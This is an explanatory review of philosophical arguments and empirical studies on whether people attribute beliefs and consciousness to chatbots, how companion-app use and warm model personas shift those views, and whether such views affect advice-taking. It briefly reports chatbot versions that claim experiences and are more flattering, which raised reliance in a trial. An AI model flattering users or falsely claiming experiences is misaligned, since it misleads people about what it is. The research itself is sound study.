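Shevlin calls a mental concept "shallow" if it applies mainly because of what a system does, and "deep" if it also depends on the mechanism inside. Nausea is deep, because the word refers to a particular bodily process. Belief is shallower, since if a friend avoids meat and campaigns against eating it, we say she believes eating it is wrong without knowing anything about her brain. On one well-known account, to believe or want something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing behaviour. An LLM might meet that condition without feeling anything. Consciousness is harder to ascribe to current LLMs, because many theorists think it requires a more integrated kind of system.

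A stricter account of belief that Shevlin discusses requires that contrary evidence feel unpleasant, which would probably exclude LLMs. He replies that this may describe human belief rather than belief in general, just as insects can see even though their light-sensitive cells work differently from ours. A sceptic can object that even a chess computer has beliefs if the definition is loose enough. Shevlin responds that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only chess, whereas an LLM can combine information from almost any subject. He suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions.

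Grzankowski and colleagues face a related objection, that chatbots have beliefs only because the philosophers chose a definition that is easy to meet. They reply that the simpler state is a real mental kind, even if human belief involves more. This reply is unlikely to persuade many people, because a deflationist would dispute that the state is mental.

Treating talk of a chatbot's beliefs as a useful fiction, like talk of a character in a play, would avoid the dispute, but Shevlin doubts that this position is stable. An actor can play an angry man because the actor has real intentions. If nothing behind the chatbot's character has anything like beliefs or goals, it is harder to explain why the fiction predicts the chatbot's behaviour so well. A deflationist could reply that training on human text is enough to explain this. Shevlin finds that reply more convincing for early, erratic LLMs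 than for current ones, which keep a consistent character while taking in new information and acting on it.

Grzankowski and colleagues treat public opinion as evidence about what words like "belief" and "desire" mean. They compare "belief" with "plant". Biologists can correct the public about kelp, which is not a plant, but ordinary usage still shows roughly which organisms a theory of plants should cover. Similarly, if people readily say that chatbots have beliefs and desires, a theory that denies it should explain why they are wrong.

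The survey evidence only partly supports this premise. People readily grant LLMs knowledge, memory and reasoning, but they gave low ratings when Chen and colleagues asked directly about beliefs and desires. People may attribute mental states to chatbots more freely in everyday talk than in surveys, as when a user says that ChatGPT "thinks" a meeting is on Tuesday, but some of that talk is probably ironic in Shevlin's sense.

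Attributions also depend on how other people describe chatbots. In the first experiment, a video of under five minutes that presented LLMs as caring companions raised cognitive ratings to 5.00, compared with 4.47 among all other participants, and emotional ratings to 2.15, compared with 1.62. Ratings also rose for capacities that the video never mentioned. Companies that market chatbots as friends could therefore increase the attributions that a philosopher might later cite as evidence.

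## How chatbot use relates to these views, and whether they affect trust

The two main studies of ChatGPT disagree about whether people who use chatbots more see more consciousness in them. In the 2023 results, people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it, according to the University of Waterloo's announcement, *Is AI conscious?* (2024). In 2024, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how often they used three kinds of product, from 0 (never) to 7 (more than once a day): digital assistants such as Siri, chatbots such as ChatGPT, and social AI, meaning companionship or role-play apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Each one-point increase in chatbot use went with a consciousness rating only 0.30 points higher out of 100, which could easily be chance (p = 0.66), while the same increase in social AI use went with a rating 4.50 points higher.

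Over seven steps, that slope implies a gap of about 31 points between people who never use social AI and the heaviest users (95% confidence interval 23 to 40). Given the averages for use and for consciousness, the fitted line runs from about 14 for people who never use social AI to about 45 for those who use it several times a day, so even the heaviest users would, on average, fall below the middle of the scale. The estimate for the heaviest users is the less certain of the two, because at least half of the sample had never used social AI.

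The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The 2024 slopes appear to come from a single model that includes all three kinds of use, so the chatbot slope compares people who use social AI equally often. If heavy ChatGPT users also tend to use companion apps, ChatGPT use could be linked to higher ratings when analyzed alone, but not once the model accounts for the apps. The 2024 confidence interval is also compatible with a modest link, with a gap of up to 11 points between people who never use chatbots and the heaviest users. The 2024 data are public, so anyone could rerun the model without social AI.

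### Why companion app users might see more consciousness

The 31-point gap is a correlation, and at least three things could explain it. Talking to a companion app might persuade people that chatbots are conscious. People who already tend to see minds in machines might be more likely to download the apps. Or some other trait, such as wanting company, might make people more likely both to use the apps and to believe chatbots are conscious.

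Participants rated ChatGPT, not Replika, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that use changes beliefs. If talking to a chatbot were enough to do this, the heaviest users of ChatGPT should have given it the highest ratings. Perhaps companion apps are more persuasive than ordinary chatbots, and their users apply their conclusions to ChatGPT too. Some evidence suggests that people carry over their views in this way. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had an AI companion began using an unfamiliar chatbot. In the first week they tended to rate it much as they rated their own companion, and their ratings then changed from week to week.

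Careless answers could also contribute to the slope of 4.5. Most people reported little or no social AI use and gave ChatGPT a low rating, so anyone who clicked at random would tend to score high on both. But if 25 of the 410 participants had clicked at random, this would account for less than one point of the slope.

### What happens when researchers control the exposure

Reading a few replies seems to be enough to make people see more mind in a chatbot, at least briefly. A 2023 preprint by Jacobs and colleagues found this effect after brief exposure to ChatGPT, and Colombatto and colleagues report that three answers were enough. The size of the effect depended on how prone a person was to anthropomorphize. Reading replies can also change how people see their own minds. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked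 people about their own minds before and after they read LLM responses. Afterwards, people rated their own capacities to act and to feel more highly, but thought of these capacities as less uniquely human.

The best evidence on longer use comes from a randomised trial with 2,028 UK adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Each participant talked to one version of an LLM for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how "relationship-seeking" they were. The warmest joked, expressed emotions, talked about itself and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and impersonal. The researchers created these versions by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which they could strengthen, weaken or reverse.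 They didn't rely on written instructions because users can often talk a chatbot out of those.

At the end, people who had talked to the warm versions were more likely to say that AI assistants seemed conscious during interactions, by 11.0 points out of 100. The difference was only 4.9 points when Kirk and colleagues asked whether AI assistants really are conscious, have emotions, know that they exist, and feel pleased or upset. Most participants still believed that AI was not truly conscious.

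Because the researchers assigned participants to the different versions, earlier beliefs and personality cannot explain these differences. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, and the researchers asked about consciousness only at the end. The cold versions may have lowered belief in chatbot consciousness as much as the warm ones raised it, so the trial doesn't show that using a chatbot raises that belief compared with not using one.

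In a separate study, about 1,300 people had one conversation with a chatbot and answered the same questions a month later. The difference in belief between the warm and cold versions was 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. This does not necessarily contradict Jacobs and colleagues, since the effect of a few replies could fade within a month.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The control group rated how humanlike the word games were, not how humanlike chatbots were, so the study can't show whether using Replika leads people to see chatbots as more humanlike.

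The study is more informative about who sees a mind in a companion app. Before learning their assignment, participants said how much they wanted someone to talk to, support, or company right then. Among the 78 people who completed the study with Replika, those who wanted this more tended to anthropomorphize it more (a rank correlation of 0.40). There was no such relationship for the word games. Loneliness, measured with a standard questionnaire, was almost unrelated to anthropomorphism (a correlation of 0.03). More positive attitudes towards AI beforehand also predicted more anthropomorphism.

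These people had not chosen Replika, so the correlation must reflect how they responded to it. Guingrich and Graziano also cite earlier work in which people said they sought out companion chatbots partly because they wanted to connect. If both findings hold, wanting company could produce some of the 31-point gap without the apps changing anyone's beliefs.

Companion app users also seem to select themselves. Four weeks after the study ended, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the app, while 40 of 65 word-game players had kept playing. Most people who try a companion app at a researcher's request apparently don't want to keep it, so people who use one every day are probably unusual.

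Earlier beliefs may partly explain why they are unusual. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people at places such as fairs and a museum, asked what mental capacities they thought AI had, and then had them talk to a Replika character called Jackie for 15 minutes. Those who already thought that AI could feel were more likely to see Jackie as a potential companion, especially one they could feel in tune with. Before the conversation, half the participants had read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and the other half had read that it had neither. The two groups' ratings of Jackie's mind diverged slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

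All three explanations are probably partly right. Using a warm chatbot for a month shifted belief by about 5 points relative to using a cold one, so use probably causes some of the gap, and people who have used companion apps for years may have changed more. But the evidence on who wants these apps, and who sees a mind in them, suggests that a good part of the gap existed before people started using them.

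### Replies and descriptions that make a chatbot seem conscious

Companion apps may seem more conscious than other chatbots because of how they reply. Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, summarise a survey in which 123 South Korean adults rated how conscious an AI seemed in 99 passages from its replies. The researchers coded each passage on eight features: self-reflection (reflection on its own thinking), logical reasoning, empathy, emotional expression, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and subjective expression. Self-reflection and emotional expression raised the ratings more than knowledge did. Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, give "I might be wrong" as an example of self-reflection, and add that references to a personal past have a similar effect.

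Respondents differed widely from one another, which these averages don't show. The researchers fitted a separate model for each respondent to see which features predicted that person's ratings. For 82 of the 123, the eight features together predicted the ratings better than chance, and these people fell into seven groups. The same feature could raise one person's rating and lower another's. For instance, one person might take an expression of sadness as a sign of feeling, and another might take it as a sign of a script.

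This would help explain why social AI use predicted ratings in 2024 but chatbot use did not. A companion app that talks about its moods gives people the kind of cue that raises ratings, while a chatbot that helps with a spreadsheet mostly displays knowledge.

How chatbots are described also affects these views, even among people who have rarely used them. In the 2024 video experiment by Chen and colleagues, only the film presenting LLMs as companions raised ratings, while one presenting them as useful tools made no difference. Most participants had never used any LLM product other than ChatGPT, and 47% had used ChatGPT only a few times. Some companion app users may therefore have formed their view from advertising before their first conversation.

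### What growing use should do to national opinion

Pew Research Center found that the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. If using chatbots leads people to attribute more consciousness to them, the national average rating should also have risen, but probably not by much. Suppose the additional 16% of adults went from never using chatbots to using them weekly, which is five steps on the 2024 scale. With a slope of 0.30 per step, the average consciousness rating would rise by about a quarter of a point. Even the highest slope in the 2024 confidence interval would raise it by only 1.3 points, which two surveys of 1,000 people each would probably not detect. If the new users treated chatbots as companions, and the slope for social AI were entirely an effect of use, the rise would be 3.6 points.

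If people who already see minds in machines simply take up chatbots sooner, growing use should not change national opinion. Average belief among users should fall as more sceptical people join them, and use should become a weaker predictor of belief. The 2023 and 2024 studies roughly fit this pattern, though they had different samples and probably different analyses. If a trait such as wanting company leads people both to use chatbots and to see minds in them, national opinion should change only when that trait becomes more or less common.

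The share of Americans who believe that a sentient AI exists barely changed between 2021 and late 2024, which is consistent with any of these accounts. Opinion could also shift among people who use chatbots no more than before, because chatbots have changed. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a 10-point scale. The clearest test would be to survey people before and after they start using a companion app and compare them with similar people who never start.

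### Calling a chatbot a friend

The distinction between chatbots and social AI has become less clear since 2024. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) reported in August that 27% of US adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with LLMs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. YouGov surveyed 1,000 of these users for the center in May. In that survey, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% said the relationship was "more complicated". Those who considered it a friend make up about 8% of all US adults online.

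In the results that the center highlights, 43% agreed that AI "understands me as a person" and 36% that it "cares about my well-being". These are the closest to a measure of whether people think AI is conscious or has feelings, but none of the highlighted results comes from a question about either. A user who says that AI cares may only mean that the chatbot gives considerate answers or tells them to see a doctor.

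Calling a chatbot a friend is even weaker evidence that someone thinks it is conscious. People can use the word because the chatbot is reliable and pleasant to talk to, as they do with a diary or a favourite book, and someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious may not like it. In the UK trial, the warm versions moved people's view of the AI 14.5 points from tool towards friend, about three times the change in belief about consciousness. It would be a mistake to add the 31% to the estimates of how many people think chatbots are conscious.

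### Whether people who see a mind take more advice

A common worry is that people who think a chatbot is conscious will trust it too much. Colombatto and colleagues tested this with a quiz. On each of 40 trials, participants saw two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, and chose the one with the larger or smaller population. The screen then showed "ChatGPT's choice", and they could keep their answer or switch.

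The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier. The researchers matched each participant with one of ten such people so they could control the advice's accuracy and appearance. The advice was right 62% of the time, about as often as participants' own first answers. It contradicted those answers on 39% of trials, or about 15 of the 40, and participants switched on 58% of those trials. Their accuracy stayed at 63% after switching.

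The switching rate measures how willing people were to follow ChatGPT, not whether following it was wise. They received no feedback on whether the advice was right, and they switched about as often in the second half of the quiz as in the first. Anyone who believed the advice came from ChatGPT had a good reason to switch, since the real ChatGPT would probably have answered most of these questions correctly.

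People who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence-related states switched more. A rating 10 points higher went with roughly 3 percentage points more switching, at least among people who saw little capacity for experience in it. Higher ratings for experience-related states went with less switching. Colombatto and colleagues call this second relationship weak, but it may be stronger than that. When they analysed individual decisions instead of each person's overall rate, the coefficients for intelligence and experience were almost equal and opposite, at 0.44 and −0.45. To explain the negative relationship, they suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts.

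Consciousness ratings had a correlation of −0.10 with switching (p = 0.04). The p-value deserves little weight, because the researchers had planned for 200 participants and recruited more after an inconclusive first result. They also ran Bayesian tests, which compare how well rival hypotheses predict the data. These tests did not show whether the true correlation is zero or slightly negative, but they gave strong evidence against the common worry that it is positive. The data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one.

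People who gave higher consciousness ratings did, however, say that they trusted ChatGPT's advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), and those who said they trusted it more switched more (0.41). The published correlations together imply that among people who expressed the same general trust, those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious switched less (a correlation of about −0.23).

Colombatto and colleagues think consciousness ratings may fail to predict whether people switch their quiz answers because the ratings combine judgments of intelligence, which encourage people to take advice, with judgments of experience, which discourage it. That doesn't explain why people who give higher consciousness ratings also say they trust the chatbot more. A simpler possibility is that some people choose high numbers on every scale, which would make ratings of consciousness and trust rise together without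 affecting whether people switch answers.

Social AI users showed a similar split, giving ChatGPT higher consciousness ratings but taking less of its advice. The heaviest users switched to follow its advice about 16 percentage points less often than people who never used social AI. People who often used digital assistants switched more often, perhaps because they are used to asking a machine for facts.

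A population quiz is a narrow test of trust. The questions have correct answers, participants had nothing at stake, and whether ChatGPT can feel has no obvious bearing on whether it can give Colombia's population correctly. Someone asking whether to leave a partner might care a great deal about whether the adviser understands heartbreak. People do ask chatbots for this sort of advice, and in the Elon poll, 53% of companion users agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people.

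In the UK trial, reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on what it said. The warm versions raised reliance by 2.7 points out of 100, and talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6 points. The warm versions also made AI seem more conscious, but they were friendlier and more flattering too, so any of these qualities could have increased reliance. Repeating the advice experiment with personal dilemmas, and measuring beliefs about the chatbot beforehand, would better test whether seeing feelings in a chatbot makes people follow its advice.
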